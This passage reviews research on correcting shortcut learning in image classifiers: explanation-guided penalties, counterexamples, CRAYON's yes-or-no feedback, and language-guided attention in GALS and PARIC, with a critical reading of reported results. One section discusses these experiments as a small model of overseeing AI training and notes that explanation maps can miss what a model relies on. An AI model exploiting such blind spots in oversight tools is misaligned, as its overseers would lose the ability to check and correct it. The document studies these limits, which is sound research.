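If the prediction and the explanation are both right, the person has nothing to correct. If the prediction is wrong, the person supplies the right label. Shortcuts show up when the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong. The person then marks the parts of the input that the explanation wrongly includes as relevant.

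Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, divide the loop into four modules: Select, Explain, Obtain and Revise. Interactive methods often select the examples on which the model is least certain. This could easily miss the images that would reveal a shortcut, because a model with a good shortcut is confident and correct on most of its training data. Friedrich and colleagues selected examples at random in their own experiments.

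### Penalties and counterexamples

A correction can be used in training as a mask for a guidance loss. Teso and Kersting instead turn it into counterexamples, which are copies of the input that keep the label but change the marked part. For example, making five copies for each of three marked parts gives 15 new training examples. Their method works with any kind of model because it needs no gradients.

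In the two-feature example, the training input (1, 3) has the target 1, and a person has marked x₂ as irrelevant. Setting x₂ to 0 gives the counterexample (1, 0), also with target 1. A linear model that fits both must satisfy w₁ + 3w₂ = 1 and w₁ = 1, so the only solution is the correct weights, w = (1, 0). Counterexamples can also detect the flat tanh unit that the gradient penalty missed. The model with v = 1 and w₁ = 0 outputs −1 on the counterexample (1, −3), where the target is 1, so its classification loss is large.

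But the new value has to break the correlation between the shortcut and the label. Teso and Kersting allow random values, chosen alternatives, or values from other training examples of the same class. Values from the same class don't help if every example in that class contains the shortcut. For example, if every waterbird is photographed on a lake, replacing one waterbird's background with another's still leaves a lake in the image.

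*Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) compared counterexamples with the gradient penalty on small pictures of clothing with the same kind of grey patches as Decoy MNIST. Test accuracy was 48% without corrections, 82% with one counterexample per image, and 85% with three or five. The gradient penalty also reached 85%.

### Diseased leaves and the jelly under them

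Schramowski and colleagues' main experiment used a shortcut that nobody had planted. They photographed discs of healthy and fungus-infected sugar beet leaf on agar, a nutrient jelly. Their hyperspectral camera recorded many wavelengths, including some invisible ones. A network trained on these images reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) of 99%, which the researchers found suspicious for such a difficult task.

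For infected samples, Grad-CAM maps highlighted the agar, even when the leaf had visible disease spots. The agar under infected leaves reflected light differently from the agar under healthy ones.

A plant physiologist looked at the explanations and decided that the background was never a valid reason for a prediction. The researchers applied that decision to every image, using a mask that was 1 everywhere except on the leaf, and retrained the network with a penalty on the gradients of its last convolutional layer. They therefore simulated the interaction instead of having an expert correct images one by one.

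They had no test images without the agar, so they replaced the background in the existing ones.

| Test images | Unguided | Guided |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 95% |
| Background set to its average colour | 81% | 87% |
| Background set to the average colour of whole images | 50% | 82% |

In the last row, the unguided network did no better than chance. The guided one did much better, but its accuracy was still 13 points lower than on the original images. It may still have relied partly on the agar, or the altered images may have been unlike anything in its training data. The researchers chose the penalty's weight by inspecting the maps, so these accuracies are better evidence of success than the improved maps are.

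The same correction failed on ordinary colour images. Schramowski and colleagues tried weights from 0.1 to 1,000, but the network never fully ignored the background. They attribute this to much of the useful evidence in the leaf lying outside the visible range. Pointing a model to the right region may not help much if it can't find enough information there.

### A rule in place of hand-drawn masks

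Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, tried to stop a classifier from relying on the coloured patches in the ISIC skin images. To find the patches without hand-drawn masks, they used a program that divided each image into regions and picked out those whose average colour was far from the typical skin tone in the data, which was that of white patients.

Their penalty uses contextual decomposition instead of a gradient. Contextual decomposition splits the class score into the part that comes from a chosen region and a remainder, and carries the split through every layer. Training then pushes the patch's part towards zero. The calculation needs only a forward pass, so it avoids taking the gradient of a gradient and uses much less memory.

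The table gives results on test images without patches. F1 combines the share of cancers the model finds with the share of its cancer predictions that are correct.

| Training | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, all images | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary, images with patches left out | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 0.89 | 0.61 |

The gain is real but small, and just discarding the images with patches achieves more than half of it. The gradient penalty's poor result is hard to interpret because memory limits forced Rieger and colleagues to train it with small batches and kept them from searching more widely for good settings.

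A rule can also describe a shortcut that isn't tied to a particular part of the image. In a dataset of digits where colour predicted the label, Rieger and colleagues penalised the contribution of individual pixels, which carry colour but not shape. This raised accuracy on test images with inverted colours from 0.2% to 31.0%, which is still poor.

### What if the masks are meaningless?

Friedrich and colleagues compared six methods and included a control that most earlier work lacked. Besides correct masks, they tested masks that covered only half of the grey patch in Decoy MNIST, and arbitrary masks that covered neither the patch nor the digit. The table shows the change in test accuracy relative to an unguided model, in percentage points. The last column is for skin images without patches.

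| Method | Digits, correct masks | Digits, half masks | Digits, arbitrary masks | Skin, correct masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-gradient penalty | +19.9 | +19.6 | +3.3 | −0.3 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | +18.5 | +9.5 | −4.2 | 0.0 |
| Influence-function penalty | +20.2 | +17.2 | −22.1 | −8.1 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | +18.2 | +17.9 | +17.8 | −0.5 |
| Reward for relevant pixels | +17.7 | +17.7 | +4.1 | −0.7 |
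| Counterexamples | +20.0 | +6.7 | +0.3 | −0.9 |

(Influence functions estimate how much each training example affects a prediction.)

On these digits, Rieger and colleagues' penalty did almost as well with arbitrary masks as with correct ones, so nearly all of its benefit came from something other than the information in the mask. Friedrich and colleagues didn't repeat the control on skin images, but their result on the digits is a good reason to doubt that the small gain on skin images came from pointing out the patches.

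The input-gradient penalty looks much better in this test. It also needed only a few dozen annotated images to overcome the patch, while counterexamples needed considerably more. Half masks made counterexamples much less effective, because the new images still contained the other half of the patch.

No method improved accuracy on the skin images, but the maps did improve. With the Grad-CAM penalty, the share of the patch area that Grad-CAM highlighted fell from 35.2% to 0.9%, while accuracy stayed at 88.4%. Friedrich and colleagues count this as a success, though one would expect the same result if training had changed little besides the map.

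### Asking only for yes or no

In CRAYON, a method by Lee and colleagues, people answer one yes-or-no question about each image. The method takes a classifier that already relies on a shortcut and computes a Grad-CAM map for each training image. For Waterbirds, participants saw the image with its highlighted areas and answered "Is the strong highlight mainly on the bird?" Two people judged each map. It counted as relevant if both said yes and irrelevant if both said no. If they disagreed, the researchers did not use the map for guidance. Across three datasets, 5,893 people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

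CRAYON then fine-tunes the classifier with two guidance losses. M is the original model's map and M′ the map of the model in training, each scaled so that its highest value is 1:

relevant maps: sum over positions of M′ · (1 − M)

irrelevant maps: sum over positions of M′ · M

The first loss penalises highlights outside the approved area, and the second penalises highlights inside the rejected one. Suppose an image has only two regions, a bird and water, which the original map scores 0.2 and 1. Both participants answer no. The second loss is 0.2 · 0.2 + 1 · 1 = 1.04 if the model keeps this map, and 0.4 if it swaps the two values.

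However, a "no" doesn't show where the bird is, so in a real image the second loss would also fall if the highlight moved from the lake to the sky. A "yes" gives more information, which is consistent with the results on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was 67.38% with the relevant loss alone, 46.57% with the irrelevant loss alone and 72.31% with both. Since the approved maps come from the original model, the method probably works best when that model already relies on the bird in a fair number of images.

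In a second version of CRAYON, people judge neurons instead of images. For each of the 2,048 neurons in the layer before the output, the researchers found the three image patches that activated it most strongly and asked people whether each patch showed part of the bird. They removed the 1,034 neurons for which most answers were no, then retrained the final layer.

Lee and colleagues also tested CRAYON on two other datasets. In Biased CelebA, the task is to recognise a smile, but nearly all the black-haired people in the training photographs smile and almost none of the blond people do. The Backgrounds Challenge has nine broad classes, such as dogs and fish, and its test images have backgrounds taken at random from other images. The table gives overall accuracy for the Backgrounds Challenge and worst-group accuracy for the other two datasets, in per cent.

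| Method | What people supply | Waterbirds | Faces | Backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | nothing | 28.35 | 32.60 | 78.27 |
| Best of seven methods without annotations | nothing | 61.65 | 64.98 | 79.91 |
| Best of four methods with masks | masks | 64.58 | 42.16 | 80.11 |
| Box method | boxes | 66.36 | 33.34 | 80.82 |
| CRAYON, maps | yes or no | 72.31 | 83.29 | 80.85 |
| CRAYON, neurons | yes or no | 68.97 | 69.51 | 78.61 |
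| CRAYON, both | yes or no | 76.04 | 84.38 | 81.66 |

The full method beat all 12 competitors on all three datasets. Lee and colleagues suggest that masks and boxes do worse because they contain only zeros and ones, whereas a model's map varies continuously.

On the Backgrounds Challenge, boxes practically tie with the map version of CRAYON. The gap is very large on the faces dataset, but that dataset has no masks. The researchers made their own by covering the eyes and mouth at fixed positions. The boxes around those areas also included cheeks, where hair often falls, so the comparison hardly tests careful human masks.

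The original model was also weak on Waterbirds. Its worst-group accuracy was 28.35%, whereas Petryk and colleagues got 73.07% from an unguided ResNet50, which is close to CRAYON's final score. Lee and colleagues also reused the maps and answers from their ResNet50 to guide ConvNeXt, a newer kind of network, which may be a better test. ConvNeXt's worst-group accuracy rose from 66.23% to 76.73%, so the answers still helped a stronger model, though much less than they had helped the original.

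### How much human work does this take?

Annotating all 4,795 Waterbirds images takes 9,590 answers, two per image, but most of them turned out to be unnecessary. With annotations for 500 images, about 10% of the training data, the map version reached 69.69% accuracy in the worst group and the full method reached 74.67%. Both need 1,000 answers about maps for those images, and the full method needs another 2,060 about neurons. R4 also still worked when only a fifth of its training images had masks.

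Making a mask requires someone to trace an outline, while a box requires marking only two opposite corners and takes even less work when people draw it coarsely or only on some images. Eye tracking requires no drawing but needs special equipment. Answering a yes-or-no question is clearly less work than tracing a bird, but Lee and colleagues counted answers without reporting how long each one took. They also gave the competing methods ready-made masks and boxes, so their experiments compare accuracy but not accuracy per hour of work.

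When software can find the irrelevant region, a rule probably takes the least human effort. The plant physiologist made one decision for 2,410 samples, and Rieger and colleagues' colour rule covered more than 20,000 images. Both rules depended on someone first noticing the shortcut.

### When nobody suspects the shortcut

The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) treats detection as a prerequisite for correction, since many correction methods require knowing which shortcut to remove. CRAYON partly avoids this requirement. Its participants need to recognise a bird and see an attention map that reveals the problem, but they don't need to suspect beforehand that the model relies on the water.

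In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations can reveal a shortcut. They planted shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. Each shortcut was a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To check that a model used the shortcut, they added it to images that lacked it and counted how often the prediction switched to the associated class. They classed a model as reliant on the shortcut if more than 85% of predictions switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% did.

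Researchers who knew what to look for could see the tag and the stripes highlighted in attribution maps, but maps of normal models highlighted them too. For the dog photographs, Adebayo and colleagues compared input-gradient maps with an ideal map that showed only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. The maps scored 0.71 for the model that relied on the tag and 0.76 for the normal model. Someone looking at the normal model's map would have wrongly concluded that it used the tag as a shortcut. The blur was hard to detect even for people who knew about it.

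They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 to 5. They told only some participants about possible shortcuts. The table shows the median rating of the models that relied on a shortcut.

| Explanation shown | Not told | Told |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution map | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
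| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |

Participants who had not been told about the shortcut never clearly rejected a defective model. Among those who had been told, only concept scores led to rejection. These scores measure how strongly a chosen concept, such as stripes, affects the model's prediction of a class, so someone has to think of the concept first.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that explanations contain more information than people can see. They trained a classifier to judge from an explanation whether a model relied on a shortcut, then tested it on new models. Using attribution maps for images of simple shapes, it was right 80% of the time when the shortcut was a small square, 83% when it was a stripe and 72% when it was noise across the whole image, compared with 50% for guessing. But for each shortcut, the classifier had learned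 from 140 models whose reliance on it was already known. The result shows that better tools are possible, but this classifier isn't yet one of them, because someone who doesn't suspect a shortcut won't have such models to train it on.

Correcting one shortcut sometimes reveals another possible one. After Friedrich and colleagues penalised attention to the skin patches, the maps highlighted dark corners in the images, which the researchers had not considered. Given the false alarms that Adebayo and colleagues found, the model's reliance on these corners is best treated as a hypothesis. Altering the corners and checking whether the predictions change would test it.

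### A small-scale model of overseeing training

Quintin, who reviews papers for the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, sees a wider use for these experiments. Many proposals for keeping advanced AI safe involve inspecting a model during training and correcting what it learns, usually through mechanistic interpretability, which traces the model's internal computations. Quintin wrote that such methods could not yet supervise a full training run, but that attribution maps could. Researchers can therefore use the maps now to study how people should give feedback, how to measure its effects, and how to work with imperfect tools that training may exploit.

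Quintin expects many alignment researchers to consider input maps insufficient for supervising an AI's training, but argues that the experiments are worth doing even if those researchers are right. This seems reasonable for lessons about procedure, such as the need for arbitrary-mask controls, which would apply to any explanation tool. The argument is weaker for predicting how well oversight would work, because most of these experiments begin with a shortcut that the experimenters already know and can test for. Participants did badly when Adebayo and colleagues did not tell them about the shortcut, and their position is closer to that of a real overseer.

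Quintin also suggests a way to test the maps, in which researchers mark every feature that could reveal the label and penalise the model for using any of them. If the maps then show no reliance on those features but accuracy stays high, the model must be using them in a way the maps don't show. Input gradients would fail this test on the flat tanh unit.

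## How can a sentence tell an image classifier where to look?

Even yes-or-no answers require thousands of judgements when people give them for each image. Writing one phrase for the whole dataset would take far less work, provided that software can find the pixels the phrase refers to. *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification* introduced a method called GALS that does this. A person writes "a photo of a bird", and the vision-language model CLIP maps where the phrase applies in each training image. This map replaces a hand-drawn mask in the guidance loss.

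CLIP learned from 400 million images and captions collected from the web, where "bird" is a common word but "landbird" is not. When Petryk and colleagues had CLIP choose between the two class names, with no further training, it did worse on Waterbirds-95% than an ordinary network trained on the task. GALS therefore uses CLIP only to find the bird and trains a smaller classifier to identify which kind it is.

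The method also allows a different phrase for each class. The Waterbirds experiments used only the word "bird", which seems wise, because a phrase containing "water" might lead CLIP to highlight a lake in the background.

### One image, step by step

Take a training image of a gull on a lake. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. CLIP's training pulled the lists for matching images and captions together and pushed the others apart, so the similarity between two lists measures how well a phrase fits an image. GALS uses that similarity as follows:

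1. CLIP encodes the image and the phrase "an image of a bird" and computes their similarity.
2. Grad-CAM treats the similarity as the score to explain. Applied to the last convolutional block of the image encoder, it gives a 7 by 7 grid.
3. The same calculation with "a photo of a bird" gives a second grid, and averaging the two reduces noise. (Occasionally one grid is zero everywhere, and then only the other counts.)
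4. Software enlarges the grid to the image's 224 by 224 pixels and scales its values to lie between 0 and 1.

All this happens once per image, before training. The classifier, a ResNet50 already trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet, then learns from the labels and the maps together:

L = −(1/m) Σᵢ yᵢ · log ŷᵢ + (λ/m) Σᵢ |∂y/∂Xᵢ · (1 − Aᵢ)|

Here m is the number of images in a training batch, and Aᵢ is CLIP's map for image i, with high values for relevant pixels. The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second multiplies the classifier's input gradient at each pixel by 1 minus the map's value there and adds up the absolute values. If the map is 0.9 on the gull and 0.1 on the lake, a gradient on the lake adds nine times as much to the loss as the same gradient on the gull. After training, the classifier runs like any other ResNet50, without CLIP or a phrase.

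This is the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues with absolute values instead of squares and a graded mask instead of a binary one. The penalty doesn't require a large gradient anywhere on the bird, so the classifier can use the beak, the plumage or whatever else separates the classes. It can also keep using some of the background if that lowers the classification loss enough.

But a graded mask also penalises relevant pixels, so the model may still learn the shortcut. In the two-feature example, the shortcut x₂ is three times as large as the core feature x₁, so a model can output 1 with a weight of 1 on the core feature or only ⅓ on the shortcut. With map values of 0.9 for the core feature and 0.1 for the shortcut, the penalties are 0.1 and 0.9 × ⅓ = 0.3 (times λ), so the core feature has the smaller penalty. With map values of 0.6 and 0.3, the penalties are 0.4 and about 0.23, so the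 shortcut has the smaller penalty even though the map still ranks the core feature higher. CLIP therefore has to score the bird more than slightly above the lake, and the difference has to be larger when the shortcut is stronger.

### Results on Waterbirds

Petryk and colleagues compared GALS with three other ways of training a ResNet50: ordinary training, training that gives more weight to the rarer class, and an attention branch network. The attention branch network learns a map of where to look without outside guidance, then multiplies its features by that map. They also tested CLIP by itself and a simple classifier trained on CLIP's image features. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the average weights the four groups equally.

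| Method | 95% variant, average | 95% variant, worst group | 100% variant, average | 100% variant, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no training on the task | 73.18 | 43.46 | 75.69 | 46.73 |
| Classifier on CLIP's features | 80.58 | 56.85 | 68.36 | 32.15 |
| Unguided | 86.93 | 73.07 | 69.83 | 34.31 |
| Class weighting | 86.74 | 73.66 | 70.50 | 34.82 |
| Attention branch network | 86.01 | 65.03 | 72.20 | 41.56 |
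| GALS | 89.05 | 76.54 | 79.72 | 56.71 |

On the 95% variant, GALS beat the next-best method, class weighting, by 2.88 points in the worst group. Each method's score varied by 2 to 2.4 points between runs, but the comparison uses averages of ten runs, so the small gain is probably real.

The gain on the 100% variant is much larger. Petryk and colleagues report it as 15.15 points over the attention branch network, which was the best of the other ResNet50s. CLIP by itself did better than that network, however, so the lead over the strongest alternative is about 10 points. (The paper's first version gave CLIP 43.46% on both variants, but their test images have different backgrounds.)

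If the worst group is waterbirds on land, as it usually is, 56.71% means that the guided network recognised about 364 of the 642 birds, compared with 220 for the unguided one. *Attention IoU* (2025) reports that unguided worst-group accuracy fell from 81% when the background carried no information about the class to 21% when the two were perfectly correlated. If 81% is roughly the best GALS could have achieved, it closed about half of the gap between the unguided network and that figure. Some later methods are almost equally accurate on both variants of the dataset, including the one in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026), which removes background information from a vision-language model's representations.

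Waterbirds is also easy in one respect, because the birds tend to be in the middle of the picture. In *A²* (2026), a small pretrained network had a worst-group accuracy of 32.4% with random crops and 78.7% with centre crops. A much larger network reached 94.9% with centre crops. A fixed mask that favours the centre might therefore guide a classifier about as well as CLIP's maps do on this dataset. Petryk and colleagues didn't include such a mask among their baselines, so it's unclear how much of the gain depends on the words.

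### Choosing λ with a balanced validation set

Petryk and colleagues tried λ values of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 on the 95% variant, chose 10,000 based on validation accuracy, and reused it for the 100% variant. GALS also had its own learning-rate search, whereas class weighting and the attention branch network used the same rates as the unguided network.

The validation set matters more than the extra search. It is balanced like the test set, so about 600 of its roughly 1,200 images break the correlation, two and a half times as many as in the whole training set of the 95% variant. A classifier that relies only on the background scores 50% on such a set, so the researchers could detect this reliance from ordinary accuracy and didn't use background labels to choose settings.

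If the validation images instead had the same perfect correlation as the training images, the background rule would score 100% without any guidance. Raising λ could only lower the score, since birds are harder to tell apart than lakes and forests. Tuning would therefore select the weakest guidance available.

The results on the 100% variant therefore show what GALS can do for someone who already has hundreds of images that expose the shortcut. That person could also train on some of those images, and reweighting could then address the problem. For someone without such images, a fairer way to set λ would be a rule that ignores validation accuracy. One such rule, from Ross and colleagues, is to raise λ until the two losses are about equal, but these experiments don't show how well GALS would do with it.

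### Same images, different sentence

Petryk and colleagues used the 100% variant, whose labels fit both the bird and the background, to test whether the phrase determines which of the two a network learns. For the task in which the validation and test labels name the background, they replaced "bird" with "nature scene", "outdoor scene" and "landscape", and paired each with both "a photo of" and "an image of". This time they combined the maps by taking the highest value at each pixel, presumably because a background fills more of the image than any one phrase picks out. They set λ to 1,000.

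Guidance raised the average from 86.75% to 88.97% and worst-group accuracy from 72.90% to 80.22%, a gain of 7.32 points.

This experiment is the best evidence that the content of the phrase matters. Friedrich and colleagues found that some penalties help almost as much with arbitrary masks, and GALS has no such control. But arithmetic limits what a penalty without content could achieve here. A network that calls a waterbird on land a "waterbird" is right on the bird task and wrong on the background task, so one network's worst-group scores on the two tasks can't add up to more than 100%. The guided networks' scores add up to almost 137%, so the two sets of phrases must have produced quite different classifiers.

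Not all of that difference comes from the phrases, because the unguided scores also exceed the limit, at 107%. The unguided networks in the two comparisons must have been different, and Petryk and colleagues don't explain why. If they kept the version of each network that did best on the validation set, the change in validation labels could explain the mismatch. The balanced validation set would then have helped select the task even without guidance.

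A later experiment avoids this complication. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) repeats both tasks with boxes around the birds in a random 1% of the training images, or about 48. Without guidance, the worst-group scores were 43.4% for birds and 56.6% for backgrounds. Guiding the model to look inside the boxes raised the bird score to 56.1%, and guiding it to look outside them raised the background score to 62.8%. So pointing can select which task the model learns, though the effect was moderate in both directions.

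### Meat and people

Petryk and colleagues also tested GALS on two datasets without a planted shortcut. The first, Red Meat, takes five classes from a set of food photographs: baby back ribs, filet mignon, pork chop, prime rib and steak. Nobody had cleaned the training images, so some have wrong labels. Some extras also appear more often with certain dishes, such as sauce with ribs rather than steak. The test images are cleaner. With the phrases "an image of meat" and "a photo of meat", GALS was 71.20% accurate, compared with 67.39% for the unguided network and 69.44% for the attention branch network. On the 1,250 test images, GALS gave about 48 more correct answers than the unguided network.

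The other collection contains everyday photographs of people, labelled "man", "woman" or "person" according to the words annotators used in their captions. The labels record how people looked to the annotators, not their identity. Training used 10,565 images labelled "man", 4,802 labelled "woman" and 2,822 labelled "person", and the phrases were "an image of a person" and "a photo of a person". The test set had 500 men and 500 women. The first four columns are percentages. The remaining answers were "person", which didn't count as misgendering.

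| Method | Men labelled "man" | Men labelled "woman" | Women labelled "woman" | Women labelled "man" | Ratio error | Outcome divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 83.6 | 6.2 | 66.8 | 28.6 | 0.349 | 0.071 |
| Attention branch network | 84.8 | 4.6 | 68.8 | 25.4 | 0.339 | 0.068 |
| Class weighting | 80.2 | 11.2 | 68.0 | 28.6 | 0.272 | 0.040 |
| GALS | 79.8 | 11.8 | 74.2 | 22.6 | 0.160 | 0.022 |

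The ratio error is 1 minus the ratio of "woman" answers to "man" answers. It should be zero, because the test set has as many women as men. The unguided network gave 365 "woman" and 561 "man" answers, and GALS gave 430 and 512. Outcome divergence measures how differently the model's scores are distributed for men and for women, and zero means no difference.

The abstract's "41−45%" improvement in fairness compares GALS with class weighting, the next-best method on both measures. GALS scores 0.160 against 0.272 on one measure (41% lower) and 0.022 against 0.040 on the other (45% lower). Its scores are 54% and 69% lower than the unguided network's.

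These measures overstate how much GALS improved the answers. It recognised 37 more women than the unguided network but 19 fewer men, and it labelled 59 men as women instead of 31. Those extra mistakes lower the ratio error because they add "woman" answers. If GALS had left the answers for men unchanged, its ratio error would have been 0.243, so a little under half of the improvement comes from getting more men wrong. The average accuracy for men and women rose from 75.2% to 77.0%, compared with 76.8% for the attention branch network. GALS spread the errors more evenly, which may well be worthwhile, but it hardly reduced their number.

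In *PARIC*, Nautiyal, Arranz Gheorghe and colleagues (2025) reran GALS as a baseline for their own method. GALS reached 73.30% accuracy on Red Meat, slightly higher than in the original paper. On a smaller subset of the photographs of people, its outcome divergence was 0.0729, no better than that of the unguided network in the original paper. They didn't train an unguided network themselves, so neither figure shows how much guidance helped.

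Nautiyal and colleagues' Waterbirds results are far from the original ones. They report that GALS classified 95.67% of waterbirds correctly on the 100% variant. If their test set was balanced, GALS must have been right on at least 91% of waterbirds on land, compared with about 57% for Petryk and colleagues' network. Nautiyal and colleagues give no worst-group figures, but a difference this large suggests that their test images had a different mix of backgrounds.

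### Does the classifier look at the bird?

Petryk and colleagues used the pointing game to test whether the guided networks relied on the right evidence. A model passes if the highest point of its attribution map for an image falls on the object. They made the maps with RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records how the output changes. The guidance loss acts on input gradients, not RISE maps, so the test doesn't simply measure what training optimized.

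| Method | Waterbirds, 95% variant | Waterbirds, 100% variant | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 59.98 | 46.48 | 57.80 |
| Class weighting | 59.42 | 26.34 | 49.80 |
| Attention branch network | 51.73 | 25.96 | 62.70 |
| GALS | 69.38 | 59.27 | 61.60 |

(The paper prints 62.60 for GALS on people, but its scores of 56.20 for men and 67.00 for women average 61.60.)

GALS pointed to the bird about 9 and 13 points more often than the unguided network. But on the 100% variant, its strongest evidence was still outside the bird in about four images out of ten. Pointing scores are also a poor guide to accuracy. On the same variant, the attention branch network was 7 points more accurate than the unguided network in the worst group, but it pointed to the bird barely half as often.

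### Which parts of the method matter?

GALS requires choosing which map of the classifier to penalise and which version of CLIP supplies the map to compare it with. One version of CLIP uses a ResNet50 to process images, and the other uses a transformer. Petryk and colleagues tried six combinations of these choices on validation images.

| Classifier map | CLIP version | Waterbirds-95%, average of the two classes | Women labelled "woman" | Ratio error |
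|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned by an attention branch network | Transformer | 86.93 | 68.4 | 0.306 |
| Learned by an attention branch network | ResNet50 | 86.10 | 60.4 | 0.485 |
| Grad-CAM | Transformer | 87.20 | 70.2 | 0.310 |
| Grad-CAM | ResNet50 | 84.44 | 66.2 | 0.311 |
| Input gradient | Transformer | 88.25 | 68.6 | 0.341 |
| Input gradient | ResNet50 (GALS) | 87.26 | 72.2 | 0.235 |

On Waterbirds, the input gradient was the best of the three classifier maps with either version of CLIP. The transformer gave the higher average there, but the researchers chose the ResNet50 because it was more consistent on the smaller class and on fairness. With the other two maps, it worked slightly better to penalise high values where CLIP's map was low than to make the maps match.

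The amount of data used to train the vision-language model made little difference, so finding a bird evidently takes much less pretraining than CLIP had. Petryk and colleagues replaced CLIP with a version trained on 15 million image-caption pairs, and with a similar model trained on 3 million. Worst-group accuracy on the 100% variant was 52.96% and 51.17%, compared with 55.30% for the original CLIP in the same set of three runs. On the 95% variant, all three models were within 1.4 points of one another.

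### When CLIP cannot find the phrase

If CLIP's map misses the object, the guidance loss penalises the classifier for using the right evidence. Petryk and colleagues show examples from Red Meat and Waterbirds in which CLIP highlighted the wrong area and the guided classifier failed to ignore the distractors. They expect more trouble with phrases that describe relations, such as a person in a blue shirt sitting next to a table. Even an accurate map doesn't help when the shortcut and the real evidence occupy the same pixels, as race and age do in a face.

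Tests suggest that CLIP's maps often miss the object. *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested the method GALS uses to produce its maps, Grad-CAM on the ResNet50 version of CLIP. On ImageNet photographs with outlined objects, map values averaged only 1.3 points higher on the object than elsewhere, on a 100-point scale. The highlighted area's overlap with the object (the area they share divided by the total area they cover) was 34.39%. The paper also proposes a newer way to extract maps from the same CLIP model without extra training, and its overlap was 66.05%.

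A larger ResNet version of CLIP did not solve the problem. *gScoreCAM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) used Grad-CAM maps from such a version to draw boxes around objects. The maps scored 38.90% on ImageNet-style photographs, most of which show one object near the middle. Guessing a blob in the centre scores 52.5% on this kind of task. On more complex everyday scenes, Grad-CAM scored 11.59%, and every method the paper compared did worse on pictures with more kinds of object.

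GALS works with such maps even though the two-feature example needed a clear difference between object and background. One possible reason is that average contrast understates how useful a map is for guidance. A map that highlights only a gull's head has a low average over the whole bird, but it leaves the head almost free of penalty, and the head may be enough to recognise a gull. Errors that differ from image to image may also partly cancel out over thousands of images. In addition, a single bird pasted onto a landscape is much easier to find than a pork chop on a crowded plate. Running the pointing game on CLIP's own maps would have tested the first explanation, but Petryk and colleagues ran it only on the classifiers.

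Errors that follow a pattern are more worrying, since they don't cancel out. Suppose CLIP had learned from the web to associate "bird" with branches and reeds. Its maps would then mark parts of the background as relevant, and the guidance loss would let the classifier keep using the cue it was meant to suppress. Petryk and colleagues warn that CLIP may bring such biases, including harmful stereotypes, into the classifier. *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) provides some evidence of such an association for birds. It lists words that go with individual attention heads in larger, transformer-based versions of CLIP (heads are internal components of the transformer, not attribution maps). Several heads whose words are mostly bird names, such as "tern" and "warbler", also have "bamboo" on their lists, and bamboo forest is one of the two land backgrounds in Waterbirds.

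## What have newer language-guided methods added?

GALS depends on CLIP's attention map for each image, and that map often misses the object. Researchers have since tried averaging out the map's errors, taking maps from segmentation models instead, and using language without any map.

### Getting more out of CLIP's maps

PARIC, the method of Nautiyal and colleagues, starts from the fact that one phrase fits many pictures and one picture fits many phrases. CLIP nevertheless turns each into a single list of numbers. PARIC adds a small trained network after each of CLIP's encoders, which replaces the list with a probability distribution:

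p(z) ∝ exp(−|z − ẑ|^β / α^β)

ẑ is the centre, α the spread and β the shape (β = 2 gives the usual bell curve). The spread represents ambiguity in the picture or phrase. The added networks also switch off some of their units at random, which represents uncertainty about their weights.

For each training image, PARIC draws 50 samples, computes a Grad-CAM map for each, and takes the mean or median at every pixel. It then uses the merged map in the same kind of guidance loss as GALS.

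A small example suggests that averaging the sampled maps can change little. Suppose that, before Grad-CAM's ReLU, the map's value is 0.8 on a gull and −0.1 on the lake, and that sampling moves each value up or down by 0.3. The gull's values, 1.1 and 0.5, average 0.8, the same as without sampling. The lake's values are 0.2 and −0.4, which the ReLU turns into 0.2 and 0, so the lake's average is 0.1 instead of 0. Averaging therefore leaves clear regions unchanged and adds a little weight to doubtful ones, which fits the broader maps that Nautiyal and colleagues describe. But if CLIP consistently confuses birds with reeds, nearly all 50 maps will contain the mistake. The samples also show how much the maps disagree at each pixel, but the loss doesn't use this information.

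The table shows overall accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation over five runs.

| Dataset | GALS | PARIC, mean | PARIC, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-95% | 96.93 ± 0.19 | 96.59 ± 0.36 | 96.91 ± 0.15 |
| Waterbirds-100% | 96.65 ± 0.93 | 96.69 ± 0.52 | 96.80 ± 0.51 |
| People | 68.93 ± 2.08 | 70.21 ± 1.82 | 69.57 ± 2.90 |
| Red Meat | 73.30 ± 0.44 | 73.50 ± 0.48 | 73.41 ± 0.87 |
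| Red meat, white meat or fish | 85.78 ± 0.25 | 85.90 ± 0.24 | 85.61 ± 0.15 |

On these numbers, PARIC does not beat GALS. Its largest gain is 1.3 points, on a dataset where results vary by about two points between runs. Nautiyal and colleagues also emphasise that PARIC's results vary less between runs, but five runs are too few to establish differences in variation of this size.

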